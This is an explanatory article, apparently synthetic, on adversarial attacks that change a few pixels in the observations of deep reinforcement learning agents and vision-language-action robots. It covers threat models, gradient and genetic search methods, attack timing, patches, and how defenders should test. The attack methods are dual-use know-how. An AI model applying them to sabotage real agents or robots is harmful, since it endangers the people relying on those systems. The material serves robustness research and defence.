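# Protecting deep reinforcement learning agents from attacks that change a few pixels

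## How an agent acts on pixels, and what an attack on its observations is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and it can work directly from images, such as a video game screen or the view from a car's camera. A small, deliberately chosen change to an image can change the output of a network that reads it, even when a person would not notice the change. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and it can make an agent take the wrong action.

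A dense attack can change every pixel, but each by at most a small amount ε. A few-pixel attack can change at most k pixels, each by any amount the image format allows. Researchers designed most defences for dense attacks, so anyone protecting an agent has to check how much these defences help against few-pixel attacks.

### Observation, action, reward

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent a reward. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

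The agent often receives an observation instead of the state itself. In an Atari 2600 game, the state is in the console's memory, which holds 128 bytes according to the simulator's official documentation (the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page), and the observation is a few recent screen images. The agent's policy is the function that turns the observation into an action.

The return is the total reward from an episode, such as one game. Clean return is the return without an attack, and attacked return is the return under attack. During training, the agent maximises a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

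Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN). The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Training repeatedly moves the network's estimate on the left towards the quantity on the right, using stored experience. The network has one output per action, between 4 and 18 in the games Mnih's team tried, and the trained agent takes the action with the largest output. An attack on a DQN therefore changes the action if it makes a different output the largest.

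Policy-gradient methods skip the Q-values and train a network that outputs a probability for each action. The most widely known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A companion estimate, the value function, predicts the return from each state. If an action turned out better than predicted, its advantage A is positive and training makes the action more likely. PPO restrains each update by looking at the ratio ρ between the action's new and old probability and maximising

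min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ), with c typically 0.2.

The objective stops improving after a 20% change in the favourable direction, which discourages larger changes. The trained agent samples its actions from the probabilities, so an attacker shifts those probabilities rather than flipping a single choice. The agent does not use the value function to choose actions, but an attacker can use it to decide when to attack.

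### Four grey frames of 84 by 84

Most research on these attacks uses Atari games, and nearly all of it shares one input format. The raw screen is 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues converted it to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 and cropped it to 84 by 84. They then stacked the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a version that resizes the screen directly to 84 by 84. The agent acts on every fourth game frame and repeats its action in between. Each stored frame is the pixel-by-pixel maximum of two consecutive game frames, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains as a remedy for flicker.

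An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so a single pixel is about 0.014% of a frame. The network receives four frames, or 28,224 numbers, which experimenters commonly scale to between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

These details affect how much an attacker can do with a few pixels. If the attacker alters a frame before it enters the stack, the altered pixels stay in the input for four decisions in a row, so changing k pixels per frame can alter 4k numbers in one observation. Because of the maximum, a brightened pixel survives even if it is bright in only one of the two game frames, while a darkened pixel generally has to be dark in both. Resizing reduces 33,600 screen pixels to 7,056, so an attacker who can write directly to the processed frame is stronger than one who can change one pixel on the screen.

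### The environment moves on from the true state

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. This adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s) of permitted substitutes for each state s. At every step the attacker picks a substitute ν(s) from B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment applies that action to the true state s. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. For a few-pixel attack on images, B(s) contains every observation that differs from the true one in at most k pixels per frame.

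For a fixed policy, the worst possible attacker is well defined, and Zhang and colleagues show that repeatedly applying a modified Bellman equation finds the return the policy would get against it. Finding the best policy under attack is harder. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but under attack a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no single policy is best in all states. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward once the attacker swaps the states the agent sees, while choosing actions at random still gets some.

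They also prove that an attack lowers the expected discounted return by at most α times the largest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state. The shift is measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward. This is the theoretical case for training policies whose outputs change little when the observation changes, but the bound doesn't predict how much damage an attack will do. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward, while the discounted return can never fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the attacker can shift the probabilities by about 1% or less. It is uninformative for a DQN if the attacker can change even one choice, because that is already a shift of 1.

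The formulation deliberately excludes several other problems. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities vary (a heavier robot arm, a slipperier floor) but the agent still receives the true state, so an agent trained to handle a slippery floor may still fail on an altered frame. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves change the true state. Other attacks alter the agent's actions or its reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), mainly distinguishes between altered observations and altered dynamics.

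An attacker can also tamper with training. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, altered the frames a DQN was learning from so that it drifted towards a policy the attacker had chosen. This damages the network itself, whereas an attack on a trained agent leaves the weights unchanged and ends when the attacker stops, although any lives lost in the game are not recovered.

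### How big is a change?

Four measures are in common use. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define three of them for images: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. L1 adds up the absolute changes. Take an image of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8:

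| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, +0.4, 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both changes have the same L1 size, but the dense change is four times as large in L0 and a quarter as large in L-infinity.

Changing all 7,056 pixels of a real frame by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, gives a change with L0 size 7,056, L1 size 27.7, L2 size 0.33 and L-infinity size 0.004. Turning one black pixel white gives a change of size 1 in all four measures. A defence that holds up to an L-infinity size of 1/255 therefore covers only changes 255 times smaller, in that measure, than the one-pixel change. Raising the limit ε doesn't solve this, because including a full black-to-white flip requires ε = 1, which allows every possible image.

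### Two attacks that follow the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker takes a loss J that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, computes how J changes with each input pixel (the gradient), and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J). This takes one backward pass through the network. An agent's observations don't come labelled with a right answer, so *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used the action the agent already ranked highest. For a DQN, it first converted the Q-values into probabilities, because simply picking the largest output gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that FGSM works because many tiny changes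 add up. In a linear unit with n inputs and average weight size m, they sum to εmn. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, that is about 28m, whereas one pixel moved across its full range contributes at most its own weight. By this explanation, an attacker who changes only a few pixels needs ones to which the network is unusually sensitive.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step at a smaller size. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget, takes a step of size α, moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeats: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J)), where Π moves the pixels back within the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured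 that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became the standard test. Their evidence came from image classifiers and L-infinity budgets.

Under an L0 budget, the attacker must first choose which pixels to change. A frame has 7,056 pixels and almost 25 million possible pairs of pixels, so few-pixel attacks rely on search as much as on gradient steps.

### One wrong action against one wrong label

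A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand loses only 0.1% of its accuracy, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. An agent's mistake can do more damage because it changes what happens next. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and loses a life each time the paddle misses the ball. The player has five lives, so five misses end the game however well the agent plays otherwise. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page also notes that the game doesn't serve a new ball until the player presses FIRE, so an agent that never presses it waits forever and earns no reward. Many agents have a wrapper that presses the button for them. Without one, an attacker who kept the agent from pressing FIRE could freeze the score.

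Most wrong actions don't affect the score. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two moments from a game of Pong. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, an altered frame turns "up" into "down" and the agent loses the point, but when the ball is far away, the attack has no effect on the score. Their attack therefore alters frames only when the agent prefers its top action to its bottom one by more than a set threshold. Over five games, attacking 25% of the time steps did on average as much harm as attacking all of them.

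Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, got a similar result in Pong with a different trigger. Using FGSM on every tenth frame, about 125 frames an episode, did little damage, but using it on about 120 frames where the agent's value estimate was high did far more. Both studies used dense changes, but the lesson about timing also applies to attacks that change only a few pixels. The share of actions an attacker can flip is a poor guide to the damage, and the agent's return under attack is a better measure.

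### The first demonstrations

The four 2017 studies of attacks on agents described above appeared between January and May. Behzadan and Munir published first, attacking a DQN that played Pong. They tested FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an L0-type method that greedily selects influential pixels, on 100 sampled observations. The saliency map attack always made the DQN choose a different action that they had picked at random. More than 70% of the altered observations also worked on a second, separately trained network, though that test counted changed actions and did not measure lost points.

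Huang and colleagues followed in February and measured return. They attacked agents trained with DQN and two policy-gradient methods on four Atari games. In many cases, an L-infinity change of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so storing the altered frame in 8 bits would round the change away, though it would preserve a pixel turned from black to white.

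Huang and colleagues also tested an attack with an L1 limit of the same nominal size, ε times the number of inputs, which let the attacker concentrate the change on the most influential pixels. At ε = 0.001 and 28,224 inputs, that is enough to switch about 28 inputs from one extreme value to the other. This version did the most damage of the three they compared. In one Pong frame, the most effective change within the limit was to add a fake ball below the real one. For most combinations of game and training method, the attack was nearly as harmful when the attacker had no access to the target's weights and computed the change on an agent trained by a different algorithm. Later experiments reduced the number of changed pixels to one.

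## Deciding which changes the agent must withstand

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports one-pixel attacks on agents playing six Atari games. In Breakout, changing a single pixel in the attacked frames reduced the return of agents trained with four algorithms by more than half. The attacker could set the pixel to any grey level, query the network up to 400 times per frame, and attack only frames where the agent strongly preferred one action. A threat model lists all of these limits as well as the pixel count, because two agents that both "withstand one-pixel attacks" may have faced very different attackers.

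### How many pixels, and how far each can move

Qu and colleagues describe each altered pixel by its row, its column and the amount added to its brightness, and require the new brightness to stay between 0 and 255. Their formula has no index for the four stacked frames, so "one pixel" could mean one of the network's 28,224 input values, or the same position in all four frames, which is four values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a colour pixel once however many of its three channels change, so one pixel can mean three input values. Anyone comparing two pixel limits should first convert both to input values.

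Croce and Hein note that pixels allowed to take any value tend to stand out. In one of their examples, the attack changed only 0.04% of a photograph's pixels, and the changes were still clearly visible. They consider two tighter rules. The first caps every change at a fixed amount. The second ties the cap to local contrast, so that a grey pixel of brightness x can only become x + λσ, with λ between −κ and κ. Here σ is the square root of the smaller of two standard deviations, one over the pixel and its left and right neighbours, the other over the pixel and its neighbours above and below. If the brightness is constant in either direction, σ is zero and the attacker can't change the pixel. In Pong, where the paddles and the ball are upright rectangles on a plain background, the second rule would let the attacker change little more than the corners of objects.

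Whether to limit how much each pixel can change depends on who looks at the frames. If nobody inspects what a robot's camera sends to its network, a conspicuous pixel works as well for the attacker as a subtle one, so the budget should let changed pixels take any valid value.

### Which frames, and for how long

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) defines an attack by a limit on the size of each change and a rule for choosing which time steps to attack. Qu and colleagues attack a frame when the entropy of the agent's action probabilities falls below a threshold. Entropy is low when the agent puts most of its probability on one action. Altering one pixel in each of about six frames per game cut a DQN's average return in Breakout from 224 to 13.7. An average game lasted 535 frames, so they attacked about 1% of frames. The percentage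 alone can mislead, because an attack that makes the agent lose lives also shortens the game, so it's worth giving the number of attacked frames too.

The frame stack complicates the count further. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) argue that a realistic attacker can't change the older frames in the stack. The agent may already hold clean copies of those frames in memory by the time the attacker has computed a change. An attacker who could overwrite that memory could ruin the agent's performance without computing an adversarial example. They therefore let the attacker read the memory but not write to it. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes altering what the environment sends as more realistic than altering the agent's internal state.

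An attacker who can alter only incoming frames can at first change just one of the four frames in the agent's stack. Each altered frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so six altered frames can affect up to 24 decisions, or 4.5% of a 535-frame game, and altering every fourth frame puts an altered frame into every observation. A test that alters the whole stack for one decision and then restores it models a different attacker, who changes more of that observation but leaves no altered frames in later ones. An attacker can also compute one fixed mask in advance and add it to every incoming frame, so that the whole stack carries it after four frames. Schott and colleagues note that fixed masks do less damage than changes computed for each frame, but they require almost no computation during the game.

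### On the screen or after the shrinking

The effect of changing one screen pixel depends on how the code resizes the 210 × 160 screen to the 84 × 84 frame, which can come down to one line. Each pixel of the frame covers 2.5 rows and 1.9 columns of the screen, or about 4.8 screen pixels. If the code averages over that area, turning one black screen pixel white raises a frame pixel by at most 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale, and an attacker has to change six or nine screen pixels to switch a frame pixel completely. If the code copies the nearest screen pixel instead, 7,056 of the 33,600 screen pixels each set a frame pixel outright and the other 26,544 have no effect.

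Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, note that each pixel carries more meaning in a low-resolution image. This helps an attacker who changes the shrunken frame directly, as Qu and colleagues' attacker does. But a 1920 × 1080 camera image has about 294 pixels for every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame, so after averaging, one dead camera pixel changes any pixel in the frame by at most about 1/294 of its range. That is within a dense budget of 1/255, and the Breakout result doesn't show how much harm such a fault would do.

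### The budgets side by side

With pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, these are the sizes of some changes to a full stack of four frames:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1/255 | 28,224 | 110.7 | 0.66 | 0.004 |
| One value, full range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One position in all four frames, full range | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A 19 × 19 block in all four frames, full range | 1,444 | 1,444 | 38 | 1 |

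The first row is the largest change that a dense budget of 1/255 allows. The one-value flip exceeds that budget, and a budget of one input value excludes any change to two or more values. A guarantee for one budget therefore doesn't cover most of the changes that the other allows.

An L2 budget of 1 would include every dense change of up to 1/255 per value and every flip of a single value, but not the same flip repeated in all four frames, which has an L2 size of 2.

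### What a linear score suggests

Suppose the agent's preference for its best action over the runner-up were a linear score, meaning a sum of input values, each multiplied by a weight. The agent switches actions if an attacker lowers the score by more than its current value, called the margin. A dense attack moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, so it shifts the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

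An attack that changes k input values can shift the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. It reaches that maximum only if each of those inputs can move across its whole range, since a pixel at 0.5 can move by only 0.5.

If a score has one weight of 200 and 28,223 weights of 0.5, the absolute weights add up to 14,311.5. A dense attack with ε = 1/255 then shifts the score by up to about 56, while changing only the input with the largest weight shifts it by up to 200. An agent with a margin of 100 withstands the dense attack but can fail when that one input changes.

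If the weights share the same total evenly, each is about 0.507. The dense attack still shifts the score by 56, but changing a single input shifts it by only about half a point, so the attacker would need to change 111 inputs to match the dense attack. An agent with a margin of 50 would fail against the dense attack but withstand a change to any 98 inputs.

For a linear score, robustness to dense changes depends on the sum of the absolute weights, not on the largest one. Training against dense changes pushes that sum down. In the lopsided example, it could do this by halving all the small weights, which would cut the dense shift from 56 to 28 but leave the one-input shift at 200. If the margin stayed the same, a dense attack would need changes twice as large to fool the agent, while a one-pixel attack would be as easy as before.

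A deep network might not follow this pattern. Its sensitivity to one pixel depends on the values of the others, and changing a pixel from black to white can move the input far from where the attacker measured the gradient. Image networks also usually apply the same small filters at every position, which makes an enormous weight on one pixel less likely, though later layers can still depend heavily on a particular spot. Training against changes spread over the image might smooth the network in a way that helps with both budgets, and Croce and Hein found that training image classifiers against L2 changes gave partial protection against L0 attacks. The linear example is a reason to test an agent trained against such changes on few-pixel attacks, but it doesn't predict the result.

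### What the attacker knows

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify attackers by whether they have the network's architecture, its weights, and a way to query it. A white-box attacker has all three. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may also lack the other two. An attacker who lacks all three can only compute the changes on a substitute agent, as Huang and colleagues did.

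The attacker's budget also includes queries. Estimating a gradient by nudging each input up and then down takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for one stack of frames. Qu and colleagues' limit of 400 per frame is far lower. But an Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame of a 60-frame-per-second game makes 15 decisions a second, so even 400 queries per decision means 6,000 a second. An attacker with a private copy of the network might manage that, but one who can only send frames to the running agent can't try out alternatives, because the agent acts on whatever it receives. *SEBA* (2025), which attacks simulated robots controlled from images, counts the queries made while preparing the attack as well as those made at each step. Both counts matter because an attack that makes few queries per step may have needed a great many beforehand.

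### Scattered pixels or one patch

A k-pixel budget lets the attacker change any k pixels, while a patch has to be one connected block. An 84 × 84 frame has about 10⁴⁸ possible sets of 16 pixels but only 6,561 positions for a 4 × 4 block. A defence that holds for any 16 pixels also holds for every 4 × 4 patch, but the reverse isn't true. Practical patches are much bigger. A patch that covers 5% of the frame has about 353 pixels, so a guarantee for five or ten pixels doesn't cover it.

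Recent patch attacks mostly target vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) limit the patch's area and train a single patch to work in every frame and at random positions and angles. They also note that these models learn from large sets of demonstrations, and that only some add reinforcement learning. Attacks on these models therefore show what a patch can do to a robot, but are indirect evidence about agents trained on reward.

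The damage can be severe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, raised the average failure rate on simulated tasks from 23.5% to as much as 100%, while a patch of random noise raised it only to 28.3%. On a real robot arm, their attack succeeded in about 43% of 100 trials. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ExecGap*, gave the attacker the model's weights and the robot's mechanical parameters. Their patch covered 5% of the image and cut the success rate of one model, OpenVLA, to zero on four groups of simulated tasks. A different team, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, required the attacker to design one fixed patch using only the opening frames of an episode. With 40 frames, 72% to 90% of episodes failed,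 depending on the group of tasks. With 10 frames, 33% to 83% failed.

Many simulations paste the patch into the image at a fixed place. A printed patch shifts and changes shape as a camera moves, and objects can hide part of it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, simulated these effects for a 25-centimetre square lying in the scene, as seen by two cameras. They also tried a square with random colours. On FastWAM, the model they had used to design their patches, the random square cut average success from 95.5% to 62.25%, and their best patch cut it to 32.5%. So more than half of the drop came from placing any strange square in the scene. On another model, LaWAM, the random square cut success only from 99% to 92.25%, while one of their designed patches cut it to 41.75%. Without a random patch for comparison, testers can't tell whether an attack is clever or the agent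 copes badly with unfamiliar objects.

Patches also show why a frame budget doesn't limit the harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports one demonstration, on one task, in which a real arm moved where the attacker wanted while a printed patch was in view, then resumed its task when the patch was gone. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in simulation by removing the patch partway through and letting the robot continue with clean images. After the patch had affected it for two seconds, the robot completed only 36.2% of the long tasks. It completed 89.9% when random movement errors of the same size replaced the patch's effect, and 87.0% when those errors always pushed in one direction. The patch had steered the robot into situations that were unusually hard to recover from.

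Wu and colleagues relate this to a known weakness of imitation learning: small errors lead the agent into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes bigger errors. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has had practice with its own mistakes and might recover more often, but they didn't test one.

### Which real faults fit which budget

| Fault or intrusion | What changes | When | Closest budget |
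|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every pixel, usually slightly | Every frame | Dense, but random |
| Dead sensor pixel | One camera pixel, stuck at one value | Every frame | One fixed pixel, before shrinking |
| Sticker or dirt | A connected block | While in view | Patch |
| Tampered video link, or malware that edits images | Anything | Any frame | None; the intruder chooses |

Croce and Hein describe L0 attacks as a test of how a model copes with failed pixels, a sticker, or dirt on a windshield, and they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to change every pixel slightly. Qu and colleagues compare their attack to a sticker or faded paint on a stop sign. These comparisons are loose because a sticker usually covers far more than ten pixels, and a dead pixel doesn't move to wherever it would do the most harm. A worst-case one-pixel attack therefore exaggerates the danger from a dead pixel.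 The defender can measure that danger directly by fixing each of the 7,056 processed pixels at black and then at white. This takes 14,112 test games, or more if each setting needs several games to average out luck.

*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) justifies a dense budget by citing measurement errors, sensor noise and attackers who intercept the data on its way to the agent. The budget suits noise well but interception badly, because someone who controls the link can turn a few pixels from black to white as easily as change all of them slightly. Xiao and colleagues mention malware in the image-processing software and wireless tampering between a robot and its computer as possible routes for interception.

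Against intruders like these, any limit on pixel changes is a guess about what would go unnoticed. Tekgul and Marchal rule out swapping one video frame for another because it is easy to detect, but that is true only if something checks for it. If the main worry is tampering between the camera and the agent, it may be cheaper to have the camera sign each frame cryptographically, so that the agent can reject any frame altered on the way. Signing won't stop malware that runs after the check, or a sticker in front of the lens.

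## Measuring how few pixels are enough to mislead an agent

Once a defender has chosen a pixel budget, a tester has to search for harmful changes within it. Finding one proves that the agent is weak at that budget, but failing to find one proves little, because a better search might have succeeded. The strength of a claim that an agent "withstands three pixels" therefore depends on how good the search was. The most direct measurements on agents come from Qu and colleagues, who used a fairly weak search and still did a lot of damage. Researchers have since built stronger searches for image classifiers, which a tester can adapt to agents.

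### How the one-pixel search works

The attacker in this study can submit any altered observation and read the agent's action probabilities, but doesn't have its weights. Let o be the action the agent would take on the true observation s. The attacker looks for a change δ that maximises

D = (max over j ≠ o of π(j | s + δ)) − π(o | s + δ),

where π(j | s + δ) is the probability of action j after the change. If D is positive, some other action has overtaken o, so an agent that always takes its most probable action now does something else. Some earlier attacks maximised the distance between the probabilities before and after the change, which gives no such guarantee. Suppose the probabilities of three actions go from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The shift is large, but the agent still takes the first action. If they go from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.36, 0.38 and 0.26, the shift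 is tiny, but D is 0.02 and the action changes.

The proof covers only agents that always take their top action. If an agent samples from its probabilities, as PPO agents usually do, a positive D means only that another action has become more likely than o. A different action also isn't always worse. Qu and colleagues argue that any departure from the best action lowers the return, but trained agents don't always pick the best action even without an attack.

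A genetic algorithm searches for the set of pixel changes that maximises D. It starts with 10 candidate sets and keeps the two with the highest D. It then creates eight new candidates, four by combining parts of existing ones and four by adding random noise to existing ones. It repeats these steps until D is positive or the 400 queries run out.

A single pixel can take any of 7,056 positions and 256 grey levels, which gives about 1.8 million combinations, so 400 queries cover at most about 0.02% of them. A working pixel may well exist even when the search fails, and for a single pixel it is feasible to check by trying every combination. The search also stops at the first wrong action it finds, even if another pixel would have caused a worse one. For both reasons, the results probably understate what one pixel can do.

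### Choosing the moment by entropy

To decide which frames to alter, Qu and colleagues divide the entropy of the action probabilities by its largest possible value:

ζ = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log m,

where m is the number of actions. If all four actions in a game are equally likely, ζ is 1. If one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, ζ is about 0.12. In Pong, ζ is low when the ball is close to the paddle and near 1 when it is far away.

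A DQN has no action probabilities, so its Q-values are converted with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the Q-value. This preserves the ranking of the actions but makes the entropy hard to interpret. Q-values of 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 give a normalized entropy of ζ = 0.999, even if the 0.1 difference decides whether the agent keeps a life. With the same threshold, the attacker may therefore alter far fewer frames of a DQN's game than of a PPO agent's.

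In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents kept most of their return until the threshold was close to 1, while the PPO agents lost theirs at much lower thresholds. Qu's team attributed this difference to fewer frames being attacked for the DQN agents, so it isn't evidence that DQN agents are more robust. To compare two agents fairly, the number of attacked frames must be the same, even if that requires different thresholds.

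### What one to ten pixels did

Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR to play Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. A2C and ACKTR, like PPO, train a policy with the help of a value estimate, but they update the network differently. All 24 agents came from a public collection, had the same network design and had trained for 40 million steps. The team ran each setting 30 times, which averages out random variation in the game and in the search but not in training, so another DQN agent trained on Breakout might be weaker or stronger than theirs.

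In the first experiment, they raised the number of pixels from 1 to 10 and attacked every frame whose entropy was below the average. More pixels generally did more damage, and in most games four or fewer almost completely defeated the agents. In the second, they kept to four pixels and varied the threshold. They also tried a single pixel on a small number of frames. These are the clearest results:

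| Game | Agent | Pixels | Frames attacked | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | All four | 1 | Entropy below average | Falls by more than half |
| Breakout | DQN | 1 | About 6 of 535 | 224 to 13.7 |
| Breakout | PPO, A2C, ACKTR | 4 | Entropy below about 0.3 | Falls to 0 |
| Qbert | DQN | 2 | Entropy below average | 10,000 to 0 |
| Qbert | PPO | 4 | Entropy below about 0.6 | 14,000 to 2,000 |

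A high return without an attack did not protect an agent from one. In Space Invaders, the A2C agent scored higher than the DQN when neither was attacked, but its return fell faster as the attack changed more pixels.

Breakout may be an unusually easy target because the player has only five lives, so six well-timed mistakes are roughly one per life. The same one-pixel attack caused a large loss for the PPO agent when applied to 27 frames. An attacker would probably need to alter more frames in a game that lets the player recover from a missed move.

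### Reusing yesterday's pixel

Successive frames look similar, so a change that worked on one frame may work on the next. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding the previous frame's best change to the search's starting population, which they call a warm start. They picked four frames at random in each game and ran the search ten times from a random start and ten times from a warm one. The search generally found a working change much sooner with a warm start, and on several frames it took far longer or failed with a random start.

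On some frames, the old change worked without any search. Reusing a pixel makes real-time attacks more practical because the attacker needs far fewer queries, and may sometimes need none. A tester should also use warm starts, since they strengthen the search without extra computation.

### The missing control

The study leaves three gaps for a defender. It didn't test a defended agent, and it changed pixels in the shrunken input, not on the full screen. It also reports no random-pixel control, in which the attacker changes a random pixel in the same frames without searching. The comparison of random and warm starts doesn't fill this last gap, because a search followed in both cases.

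Without that random-pixel control, it is hard to tell how much of the damage in Breakout came from the choice of pixel. If random pixels did nearly as much harm, the agent would be at risk from ordinary camera faults, and training with random faults might help it. If they did almost no harm, the danger would come from a deliberate attacker. The control needs no queries to the agent beyond those made in playing the game.

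Comparing an attack with random noise can show how much of the harm comes from the attack's design. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters the sensor readings of two simulated four-legged robots. On one of them, the Aliengo, random noise cut the average reward by 1.5%, while the designed attack with the same limit ε cut it by 33.9%, so nearly all the harm came from the design. These were readings such as joint angles, so the ratio may not be similar for pixels.

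### Following the gradient: JSMA

If the tester has the agent's weights, they can use gradients to choose which pixels to try. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Behzadan and Munir used on a DQN in 2017, tries to make the agent choose a particular wrong action t. It computes how much changing each input would raise or lower each action's score, and selects inputs that would raise the score of t while lowering the total score of the others. It changes those inputs, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the agent chooses t.

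Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted JSMA to one member of a five-unit team in the strategy game StarCraft II. That unit observes 96 numbers, such as its own health, instead of pixels. They found that one number often pushes all the Q-values in the same direction: better health promises more reward whatever the unit does next. So they score pairs of inputs:

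S(i, j) = −(gᵢ + gⱼ)(hᵢ + hⱼ) if the two sums have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

Here g is the gradient of the target action's Q-value and h is the sum of the gradients of all the other actions' Q-values. With 96 inputs there are 4,560 pairs to score, but the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent make about 398 million, so using pairs on images requires reducing the number of candidates first.

The full attack also learns which wrong action would hurt the team most. It cut the team's win rate from about 99% to zero. But the team won only 3.4% of its games when the same unit acted at random, so losing one useful unit causes most of the damage and the choice of action adds little.

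Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues also compared JSMA, which changes few inputs, with a dense gradient-sign attack. Both attacks aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value. JSMA cut the team's reward of 20 by 9.78, with changes whose absolute sizes added up to 6.34 on average. The gradient-sign attack cut it by only 8.36, with a total of 20.37. Concentrating the change did more harm with less than a third of the total, though the researchers don't report how many of the 96 numbers JSMA altered.

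JSMA's weakness is that gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of a full black-to-white flip.

### Random search: Sparse-RS

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses no gradients. The attack starts by choosing k pixels at random and setting each of their colour channels to its minimum or maximum, which makes pixels in a grey image black or white. At each step it restores some of those pixels, changes the same number of others and queries the network. It keeps the new version only if the margin has fallen, where the margin is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. The attack swaps many pixels at once at first, and only a few later.

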